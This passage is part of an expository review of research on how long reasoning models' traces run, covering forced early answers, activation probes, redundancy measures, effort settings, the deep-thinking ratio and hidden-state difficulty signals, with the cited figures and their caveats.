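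A model may also reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one as it continues reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checked what answer models would give after each part of a trace, and found cases of this. Stopping every trace at its first right answer would have given higher accuracy than letting the traces run. The difference overstates what a practical stopping rule could achieve, because stopping this way requires knowing the right answer, and checking at many points gives a lucky guess many chances to count.

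Finally, training may make failed attempts longer, for example through the length bias in GRPO. But the 32-billion-parameter distilled model that Hassid and colleagues tested learned only by imitating R1's traces, so it could have picked up such a bias only from them. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, also wrote more on the relational problems it got wrong, although that comparison is between different problems.

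Zhai and colleagues argue more broadly that if training rewards only the final answer, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. They model reasoning as a series of attempted steps, each with some chance of success. Their conclusion holds only if the model can't tell whether its steps have succeeded. Suppose a problem takes three successful steps and each try works half the time. A model that recognises success and stops after its third success will always solve the problem, in six tries on average. The argument therefore gives a reason for models to keep going when they are unsure of their answer, but not for every model to write without limit.

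Training models directly on response length can have strange effects. When He et al. rewarded Qwen3 models for longer responses, much of the later growth seemed to come from the models repeating themselves without making progress. Rewarding Qwen3-4B for shorter responses shortened them at first, but their average length then began to rise again, mainly because wrong answers got longer.

These explanations are compatible, and the mix probably varies between models and tasks. To help separate them, Wang proposes giving the same model repeated attempts at the same problem with randomly assigned token budgets. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, longer reasoning would be worthwhile even though many long attempts still failed. If accuracy levelled off while traces kept growing, the extra length would be more likely to come from repetition or habits learned in training.

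## What happens to the answer when a trace is cut short or its length is set

Wang proposes an experiment that would assign the length of each attempt instead of only recording it. Several studies come close to this. They stop traces early, read the likely answer from inside the model, or tell the model how much to write, and then check what happens to the answer.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers can stop a trace partway through, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and make the model answer immediately. They can repeat this at many points in one trace, so the problem and the attempt stay the same and only the amount of text changes. If a model gives the same answer after 500 tokens as after 5,000, it didn't need the other 4,500 to reach it. A correlation across traces can't show this, because long and short traces usually differ in more than length. The result depends on how much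 the model may write when it answers, because a model allowed a paragraph rather than a single letter can continue working on the problem in its answer.

Bulut's probes used a model's internal activations to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Other probes predict which answer the model will give, without interrupting it. They can show that information about the answer is present before the answer appears in the text, but not that the model would have settled on that answer without the rest of the trace.

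Changing a model's effort setting, or stating a token budget in the prompt, tests whether writing more improves the answers the model gives in normal use. These controls can change what the model writes as well as how much, so a low-effort trace isn't simply the beginning of a high-effort one.

### How early the final answer appears

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used both forced answers and probes on an updated R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each partial trace had reached a final answer yet. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of mostly recall-based exam questions in 57 subjects. All had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

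Probes that combined information from many tokens predicted the final answer far better than probes that used one token at a time, which did little better than guessing. The best probe predicted the final answer to MMLU questions 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace.

On MMLU, probes and forced answers did well from the start of the trace, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. One question asked what people meant by "New World Order". Before R1 had written anything, the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Goodfire, where most of the team works, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word isn't meant to imply deception.

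On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The team measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during a trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe could detect it. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

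The same questions can be easy for one model and hard for another. On MMLU, the probe for the smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace, while the full-size R1's answer was available almost at once.

The rest of a trace can still be useful after an early, confident prediction. On another question, about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe's confidence in option B reached about 90% after R1 had gone through each option. After a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 came up at step 38, both the text and the probe switched to option C. The gap between the probe and Gemini measures how much the text reveals about the likely answer, which can still change.

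The study also examined reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking, which phrases such as "wait" can signal. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. About 2.0% of the steps in those traces were of these kinds, compared with 4.5% in the others. These figures support the claim that such steps are about twice as common when the model is less certain, but not the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The steps also did not reliably come just before or after a shift.

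Finally, the team tried stopping each trace once the probe was confident enough and using the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire reports these results:

| Result of stopping early | R1, MMLU | GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | R1, GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved | 68% | 61% | 33% | 26% |
| Accuracy, relative to full traces | 97% | 95% | 101% | 98% |

For R1, these figures use a 95% confidence threshold. The paper's abstract gives a higher saving of up to 80% on MMLU. The two-thirds saving came with a loss of between 3% and 5% of the right answers on the easier questions. Some of those losses may be the probe's errors, and others may be cases like the Python question, where the model would have corrected itself.

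### How much of a correct trace is redundant

Zhai and colleagues used forced answers to measure redundancy. They divided each trace into steps, forced an answer after each one, and found the first step after which the answer was correct. They counted everything after that step as redundant. If a trace has 20 steps and the forced answer is first correct after step 5, its redundancy is 75%.

In 1,880 correct traces from four models on GSM8K and MATH problems, average redundancy was between 61% and 93%, depending on the model and problem set. For six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, in at least half of the traces the model could give the right answer after one step.

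Redundancy fell as MATH problems got harder, and the number of steps needed rose steeply:

| Model | Redundancy, easiest level | Redundancy, hardest level | Steps needed, easiest | Steps needed, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.9% | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 84.7% | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| R1 distilled into a 7B Qwen model | 73.1% | 46.1% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.9% | 82.6% | 1.0 | 30.5 |

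Some of the extra length on hard problems was necessary by this measure, but even at the hardest level, the average trace continued well past the point where the model could first answer correctly.

These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace the model could do without. In one example, R1 wrote 141 steps about seating people around a circular table. The first step only set up the counting method, yet the measure treats the other 140 as redundant because a forced answer after step 1 was right. The model must have either done the remaining calculation while producing the answer or recalled the result. The measure also starts from the first step, so it can't identify problems that the model could solve without any trace. And it counts the first right answer even if the model would have changed it to a wrong one a few steps later.

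As a check, Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o mini, a conventional model. Measured this way, redundancy was between 31% and 60%. It fell most for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from about 91% to between 31% and 34%, so much of that model's apparent redundancy depended on which model was answering. Even the lower figures may be too high, because GPT-4o mini can solve some of these problems without the traces.

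They also deleted one step at a time, which changed the answer for only 0.9% of the steps in MATH traces and 4.1% in GSM8K traces. This doesn't show that a model could do without 99% of the steps in a MATH trace at once, because a trace that states a result twice can lose either statement but still needs one of them.

One can also know that a trace contains redundant steps without knowing when to stop it. Zhai and colleagues tested a simple rule that ended R1's trace when two consecutive steps finished with the same number. The rule cut the average length by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because R1 often repeats an intermediate result before the final calculation.

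One of their examples, a problem about converting between number bases, had no redundancy, since the forced answer was wrong until the last of 45 steps.

### What the later part of a trace adds

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five open models at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer at each point. Accuracy improved a great deal as more of the trace was included, which suggests that one step is not usually enough. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace.

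Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Zhai and colleagues left out wrong traces and looked for the first right answer, while Ballon and colleagues averaged over every trace. Ballon and colleagues also let the model write only one letter, so it couldn't finish a calculation in its answer. Their late gains may come partly from the model copying the conclusion that many traces state near the end.

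Ballon and colleagues compared models' answers without a trace to their answers after the full trace. Right answers became wrong on 7–11% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions. More answers changed from wrong to right, so accuracy rose overall. The models also became more confident as their traces continued, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers*, cut traces at fixed token counts instead. If a trace had already finished, they kept the model's own answer. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions.

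| Tokens allowed | Accuracy on all questions | Traces still unfinished | Accuracy on unfinished traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 100% | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% | 5.8% | 51.7% |

When only the model's usual maximum limited the trace, accuracy was 76.8%. The first 512 tokens added 9.6 percentage points, the next 1,536 added 10.8, and the next 6,144 added only 5.8, partly because fewer traces were still running. Accuracy on the unfinished traces stayed at about 50%, but those traces may still have made progress, because the ones still running at 8,192 tokens were probably on harder questions, which the model would have been less likely to get right at the start.

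On GPQA-Diamond, the same model needed more tokens to get most of the benefit. Its accuracy was 37.4% with no trace, 53.5% at 2,048 tokens, 59.1% at 8,192 and 62.6% with the full trace. GPT-OSS-120B produced shorter traces and reached 78.0% on MMLU-Pro by 2,048 tokens, compared with 78.4% with the full trace.

### Whether the content matters

A longer trace gives the model more passes through its layers, which can help even when the text is only filler. To test whether the content of real traces matters, Carlon and colleagues replaced each partial trace with other text of the same length. The table shows accuracy averaged over several trace lengths and both sets of questions.

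| Text before the answer | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens in random order | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
| A trace for a different question | 34% | 21% |

Swapping in another question's trace lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points for both models. It did more harm than random tokens, presumably because coherent reasoning about the wrong question is misleading. Ballon and colleagues found much the same. Across their five models, the full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points, the same tokens in random order raised it by 0.3 to 11, and random tokens changed it by no more than about 4 in either direction.

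Most of the benefit therefore came from the traces' question-specific content rather than the number of tokens. The maze models trained on mismatched traces are a different case, because that training had prepared them for traces that didn't fit the maze.

### Announcing a budget

Carlon and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-14B would adjust its reasoning to a limit. They told the model that it had at most 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens and asked it to choose a suitable strategy. Its traces became 12–17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On MMLU-Pro, the median trace was between 881 and 929 tokens for all four limits, compared with 1,094 when the prompt mentioned no limit. On GPQA-Diamond, only 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit.

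Probing the model's activations suggests a possible explanation. At the end of the prompt, a classifier could usually identify from the activations which of the four budgets the prompt had announced, but once the reasoning began, its accuracy was mostly no better than chance.

The text the model left out seems to have been unimportant. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, which nearly every trace stayed within, traces on MMLU-Pro were about 12% shorter than without a budget, and accuracy was 75.7% with the budget and 75.6% without it. When Carlon and colleagues cut traces with and without an announced budget at the same point, the differences in accuracy were small and went in both directions.

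Asking the model to be brief had more effect than giving it a target length. When the prompt asked for very concise reasoning and a usable answer quickly, the median trace on MMLU-Pro fell by over a third, from 1,083 to 679 tokens, and accuracy at a 512-token cutoff rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of this gain came from traces that now finished before the cutoff, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs of attempts where neither had finished. At a 2,048-token cutoff, the concise traces were 1.0 point more accurate, which could be chance.

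### Low and high effort at the same length

Effort settings had little effect on trace length in Hu and Wang's comparison with human response times, but they can matter more on harder questions. Carlon and colleagues let the two gpt-oss models finish at low or medium effort. They then cut a high-effort trace on the same question to the same length and asked for an answer.

| Model and questions | Low effort, finished | High effort, cut to the same length | Medium effort, finished | High effort, cut to the same length |
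|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 55.9% | 41.4% | 64.9% | 47.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 43.3% | 72.4% | 54.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 65.0% | 41.4% | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 75.5% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 54.9% |

The lower setting led by 14.5 to 26.3 points. This doesn't show that low-effort reasoning makes better use of each token, because the low-effort trace has reached its conclusion and the high-effort one usually hasn't.

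To separate the two explanations, Carlon and colleagues cut every trace at 512 tokens and grouped the pairs of low- and high-effort traces by which had finished. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, low effort led high effort by 19.0 points. Pairs in which only the low-effort trace had finished contributed 15.8 points, and pairs in which neither had finished contributed 3.2. In the other seven comparisons, most of the lead also came from finishing sooner. The unfinished traces showed no clear difference in quality.

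High effort can be more accurate when the trace is allowed to finish. Even between low and medium effort, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 9 points in the table above. When a completed low- or medium-effort trace led to a wrong answer, the model was often almost certain of it, which accuracy doesn't measure. In 21–36% of these completed traces, the model gave the right option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with at most 12% of the high-effort traces cut to the same length.

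### Skipping the trace

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, removed the trace entirely. They filled the reasoning section of the output with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking, then let the model continue from there. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1.

On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, the model did about as well without the trace and used less than a third of the tokens. On competition mathematics and coding, a single attempt without the trace was usually less accurate but also much shorter, so Ma and colleagues compared the two methods at similar token budgets. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model got 51.3% right without a trace and 28.9% with one, probably because many traces used up the budget before reaching an answer. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did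 better on a single attempt with the full trace.

The experiment removed the separate trace, but the model still wrote out a step-by-step solution. This makes it a much weaker test than asking for a single letter, as Carlon and colleagues did. The result suggests that a short solution can replace a long trace on some problems, but not that the model can solve them without intermediate text.

Ma and colleagues tested only models distilled from R1. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared versions of newer models with and without reasoning, mostly using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored each model by dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by how many times as many tokens the reasoning version used. A gain of 5 points for five times as many tokens scores 1. GPT-5.2 at medium effort scored 8.0 on AIME 2025 but only 1.3 on MMLU-Pro.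 Across the models tested, scores were highest on competition mathematics, coding and following detailed instructions, and lowest on questions that mainly test knowledge.

This is compatible with Qwen3-14B's 26-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Without a trace, Qwen3-14B had to answer with a single letter, whereas a model with reasoning switched off can normally explain its answer first. The newer models are also stronger, so they have less room to improve.

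### Returns to higher effort

Wani and colleagues also report what happened when users raised the effort setting on models that were already reasoning. The token increases below are approximations calculated from the study's efficiency scores. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, and LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark.

| Model | Change in effort | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Increase in tokens |
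|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High to extra high | GPQA-Diamond | +0.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5 | High to extra high | Humanity's Last Exam | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro | +1.5 | 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to extra high | AIME 2025 | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to extra high | LiveCodeBench | −0.5 | 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High to maximum | GPQA-Diamond | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
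| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High to maximum | Humanity's Last Exam | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

The gains are small for the number of tokens they took, and some of the changes could be noise. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a change of 2.3 points is less than one question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on GPQA-Diamond is about three questions. The gains on MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam are more reliable because those benchmarks have many more questions.

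Wani and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning can introduce false alternatives or confuse a model that has already found the answer. Two small declines are weak evidence for this. The table better supports the conclusion that these models already get most of the benefit of reasoning at medium or high effort.

### When longer traces lower accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning hurts performance. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Other tasks used computer code as the distraction, or required the model to predict students' grades from data that included misleading clues.

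They compared responses of different lengths in two conditions. In the controlled condition, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the natural condition, they collected five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. Only the controlled condition tests what happens when someone sets the length. In the natural condition, a model may write more because it has already become confused.

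Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer traces in both conditions. On the counting questions with irrelevant mathematics, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further in the natural condition, from 70% to 30% with five distractions. Asking R1 to reason for longer didn't have this effect, so the drop isn't good evidence that length itself caused the errors. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with higher effort when the distraction was code.

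On logic puzzles, longer attempts were also less accurate when no length was set, but asking for more reasoning improved several models' results. On standard arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

In one experiment, adding distractions to a question asking for the number of fruits made traces longer and lowered accuracy. The distractions did not change the calculation required, so trace length here followed how hard the question was for the model.

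All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests were designed to mislead them, so the size of the drops may not apply to current models. The 2026 effort figures show at most small losses, but they come from benchmarks without planted distractions.

More reasoning also helps only to a limited extent once an attempt has gone wrong. Carlon and colleagues took the beginnings of Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was right in 20–30% of cases, depending on the questions and where they cut the trace. When they let it continue for much longer, it was right in 27–38% of cases but still gave the original wrong answer in 36–56%.

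Ballon and colleagues gave wrong partial traces to other, mostly stronger models to continue. On GPQA-Diamond, these models reached the right answer in 43–68% of cases when given the first fifth of the trace, but in only 26–50% when given the first four-fifths.

### Why useful traces contain so much unneeded text

Long traces can be worthwhile even if much of their text turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens to solve each of 100 problems and another 1,000 to check each answer. It gets 90 right the first time, and checking corrects 6 of the other 10. By Zhai and colleagues' measure, the average correct trace is about 47% redundant, and 94 of the 100 checks change nothing. But without the checks, accuracy would fall from 96% to 90%.

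The model can't predict which six checks will matter. Goodfire similarly argues that if only accuracy counts, it may be rational for a model to continue even when it is already confident. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the tokens depends on what they cost and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Better stopping rules could remove some of the unneeded text. On GPQA-Diamond, a probe cut R1's token use by a third with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that some of the text is avoidable even on hard questions. However, the probe needed access to the model's activations, and the token count alone would not have been enough to determine when to stop.

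## Measures of effort other than length

Measuring a trace's length only requires counting its tokens. Researchers who run an open model can also record its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and the probability it gives each possible next token. Several groups have used this information to look for a better measure of effort.

### The deep-thinking ratio

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in the model's later layers. A model may predict the "and" in a stock phrase after a few layers, while its prediction for the digit after an equals sign keeps changing until nearly the last layer.

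After each layer l, the model has a list of numbers for the current position, called its hidden state, hₗ. Normally the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities. Chen and colleagues apply the same conversion to every layer:

pₗ = softmax(W hₗ)

The matrix W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The next step compares each layer's prediction with the prediction of the last layer, L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

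Dₗ = H((p_L + pₗ)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(pₗ)

H is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that share no tokens.

A token's prediction settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. In a model with L layers, a "deep-thinking token" is one whose prediction settles at layer 0.85 × L (rounded up) or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the fraction of tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

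In a model with ten layers, 0.85 × 10 is 8.5, so a token has to settle at layer 9 or 10 to count. (Chen and colleagues' own ten-layer illustration uses 0.8, which also lets in layer 8.) The divergences below are invented:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 | Layer 4 |
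| Digit after "=" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0 | Layer 9 |
| "so" | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0 | Layer 3 |

Only the digit counts. If 30 tokens in a 200-token trace settle at layer 9 or 10, the ratio is 15%.

The third row shows a weakness in the definition. The prediction for "so" comes close to the final one at layer 3, moves away and returns only at layer 9, but it still counts as settling early. The threshold is also loose. Suppose the last layer gives one token 90% and another 10%, while an earlier layer gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is about 0.40, so the prediction counts as settled even though the earlier layer favours a different token from the last layer.

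### How well the ratio predicts accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant made 25 attempts at every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the attempts into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins. They did the same for token count and for several measures of the model's confidence.

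The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio and −0.594 for token count. The best confidence measure averaged 0.605.

Longer attempts were usually less accurate, so brevity is a fair measure to compare with the deep-thinking ratio. Brevity's average correlation is +0.594, and it did better than the ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations. One variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, lowers brevity's average because its longer attempts were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, brevity averages 0.75 and the ratio 0.68. Leaving out a variant after seeing the results is not a fair test, but it shows that the two measures perform similarly.

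The ratio's correlation with accuracy was negative in two combinations, both on AIME 2024: −0.19 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each correlation is calculated from only five bin averages, which hide how much individual attempts vary. If accuracy in the five bins were 70%, 72%, 73%, 75% and 76%, the correlation would be 0.99, but the ratio would barely help predict whether an attempt succeeds.

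The bins may also have mixed attempts at easy and hard problems, which can create a correlation by itself. Chen and colleagues say they follow Gema and colleagues, who ranked the responses to each question separately, but don't say whether they did the same.

A second experiment avoids this problem by choosing between attempts at the same question. The researchers generated 48 attempts, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this vote was right on 94.7% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48 and 87.3% for a vote over the shortest half. On the other three benchmarks, it beat the vote over all 48 by between 0 and 0.9 percentage points. These gains are small, and another table in the paper lists the full vote on AIME 2025 at 90.0%.

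The method also used about half as many tokens, because it stopped rejected attempts after 50 tokens. A vote over 24 randomly chosen attempts would save as many tokens and would have been a useful comparison.

Ranking attempts by the ratio over their first 50 tokens worked about as well as ranking them by the ratio over the whole trace (94.7% against 94.0%). The average attempt was about 6,400 tokens long, so the useful signal was present when the model had barely started on the problem. The ratio may therefore reflect a promising opening rather than the effort that went into the solution.

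### Late settling and extra work

A token that settles at layer 35 of 36 takes no more arithmetic than one that settles at layer 5, since every token passes through all the layers. Late settling could mean that more of this arithmetic was useful, or that the model was adjusting the odds between several acceptable words.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found evidence for the second possibility in Llama 3.1 70B, a conventional model. They skipped one layer at a time. Skipping one in the second half of the stack changed the current token's probabilities but had very little effect on later tokens. They conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction rather than compute intermediate results for later use. The layers that mattered most to later tokens were no deeper for hard MATH problems than for easy ones, though the comparison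 used only 20 problems per level. Reasoning models may differ, but a prediction settling in late layers is, on its own, weak evidence of harder work.

The ratio also depends on decoding every layer with a matrix trained for the last one. An early layer might contain the right answer in a form that this matrix can't decode. The choice of divergence matters too. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with the closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence.

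A more basic objection is that accuracy doesn't measure effort. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting, its accuracy rose but its deep-thinking ratio fell. They suggest the model spread its computation over more tokens, with less revision for each, and warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

The same issue arises in two of the model's attempts at one geometry problem. The correct attempt had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% (about 700) were late-settling. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% (about 3,900) were late-settling. If late-settling tokens represent effort, the model put over five times as much into the attempt that failed.

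### The path of the hidden state

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, asked whether a model does something different on hard problems or just the same thing for longer. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions).

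To put the problems on a common scale of difficulty within each subject, they had 32 models attempt them and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 1 and about a 12% chance of solving one of difficulty 3. This measure of difficulty is empirical and specific to this pool of models. Its rank correlation was 0.55 with the programming problems' contest ratings, 0.42 with the levels of the MATH problems, and 0.56 with the number of conditions in the satisfiability problems.

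The researchers then recorded the hidden state at a given layer after every tenth token. Each hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. The successive points form a path, which the researchers call a trajectory. Its directness is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has covered 7 km but is 5 km from the start, so the directness is 5/7, or about 0.71.

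Longer paths tend to be less direct even if nothing else changes. After 100 steps in random directions, a walker is typically about 10 steps from the start, and after 400 steps about 20, so directness falls from around 0.10 to 0.05. Hard problems get longer traces, so their trajectories would be less direct for this reason alone. To remove the effect of length, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line for each model that predicts directness from the logarithm of trace length, then correlated the residuals with difficulty.

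On the programming problems, this reversed the result for reasoning models, from a median correlation of −0.73 to +0.41. For a trace of a given length, harder problems went with more direct trajectories. The table shows the medians after the correction for six reasoning models and their conventional counterparts:

| Problems | Reasoning models | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
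| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Reasoning models and conventional models differ clearly only in programming. Conventional models show the same pattern on satisfiability problems, so reasoning training can't have produced it. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that hard programming problems more visibly require choosing, revising and checking a strategy. In the four models distilled from R1, the programming effect coincided with more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt in the text, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

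The reasoning models were also much better at solving the programming problems, whereas in mathematics four of the six had slightly lower fitted abilities than their conventional counterparts. This difference in success could explain part of the contrast, but not all of it, because the gap in programming remained among correct attempts (+0.40 against −0.11).

The correction for length is a weak point. Gjølbye and colleagues tried four methods of correcting for length. The reasoning models stayed ahead in programming under all four, but by varying amounts, and two of the methods ranked the models quite differently from the main one. A second measure, of how unevenly the path bends, gave more stable results but was still partly related to length after the correction.

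If the finding holds up, trace length misses something about how these models process hard programming problems. But the finding doesn't show that directness measures effort, since one could as easily argue that a more direct path takes less effort. Like the usefulness of the deep-thinking ratio, the programming result was already present within the first tenth of the trace, so it doesn't seem to build up as the work proceeds.

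### Entropy on easy and hard problems

Entropy can also measure how uncertain a model is about each token it writes. *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) averaged this entropy over whole responses to mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. The study used 300 problems at each difficulty level and ten attempts at each problem.

In three small reasoning models, average entropy was high on easy problems, which the models usually solved, fell by roughly 22–25% on problems of medium difficulty, and rose again on hard ones, where accuracy dropped. Liu and colleagues interpret the high entropy on easy problems as overthinking, in which the model is uncertain about problems it can solve well.

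However, a model can be uncertain about the next word without being uncertain about the answer. Many words could reasonably start a sentence, but fewer could come next in the middle of a calculation. If responses to easy problems contain more commentary and less calculation, their average entropy will be higher for that reason. Either way, entropy can't be a simple gauge of difficulty, because the U shape means that an easy problem and a hard one can have the same value.

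The second part of the method uses a small classifier to choose one of three strategies before the model starts writing: "Easy", "Normal" or "Hard", each with its own prompt and token limit. The classifier's input is the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question.

These names are misleading about difficulty. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, a training problem counted as "Normal" if at least 85% of attempts were right and entropy was low, "Hard" if fewer than 60% were right, and "Easy" otherwise. So a problem the model always solved with low entropy was "Normal", while one it solved 70% of the time was "Easy". The "Hard" strategy allows only half the maximum number of tokens, on the grounds that the model will probably fail anyway.

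Choosing strategies this way reduced Qwen3-4B's token use by 22.4% compared with always using the "Normal" strategy, with similar or better accuracy. The reduction for the distilled R1 model was 9.7%. The hidden state evidently contains information useful for setting a trace's length that the models weren't fully using on their own.

### Difficulty in the hidden state

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to predict problem difficulty from the hidden states of 60 models. They trained linear probes, which predict difficulty from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. On problems from the AMC, a US school mathematics competition, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.88 with difficulty for humans. The probes predicted difficulty for language models much less accurately. As a small model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning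 method, the probes became better at predicting difficulty for humans but worse at predicting it for models.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared the two kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems, using hidden states from before the model had written anything. The table gives rank correlations for GPT-OSS-20B:

| What the probe predicts | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
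|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A simple statistical model given only which words each question contained reached 0.74 for student difficulty, so much of that signal may come from topic and wording. The figures for the language model's own success rate may fall partly because that rate is a poor target for the probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each rate from only five attempts, and the rates vary little when the model solves nearly everything at high effort.

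They also found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, including many that it could solve reliably, and that this pattern was stronger at higher effort. They conclude that trace length reflects human difficulty instead of the model's chance of failure, but length also rose as the model's success rate fell. To separate the two, they would need to compare problems that are equally hard for the model but differ in how hard they are for students.

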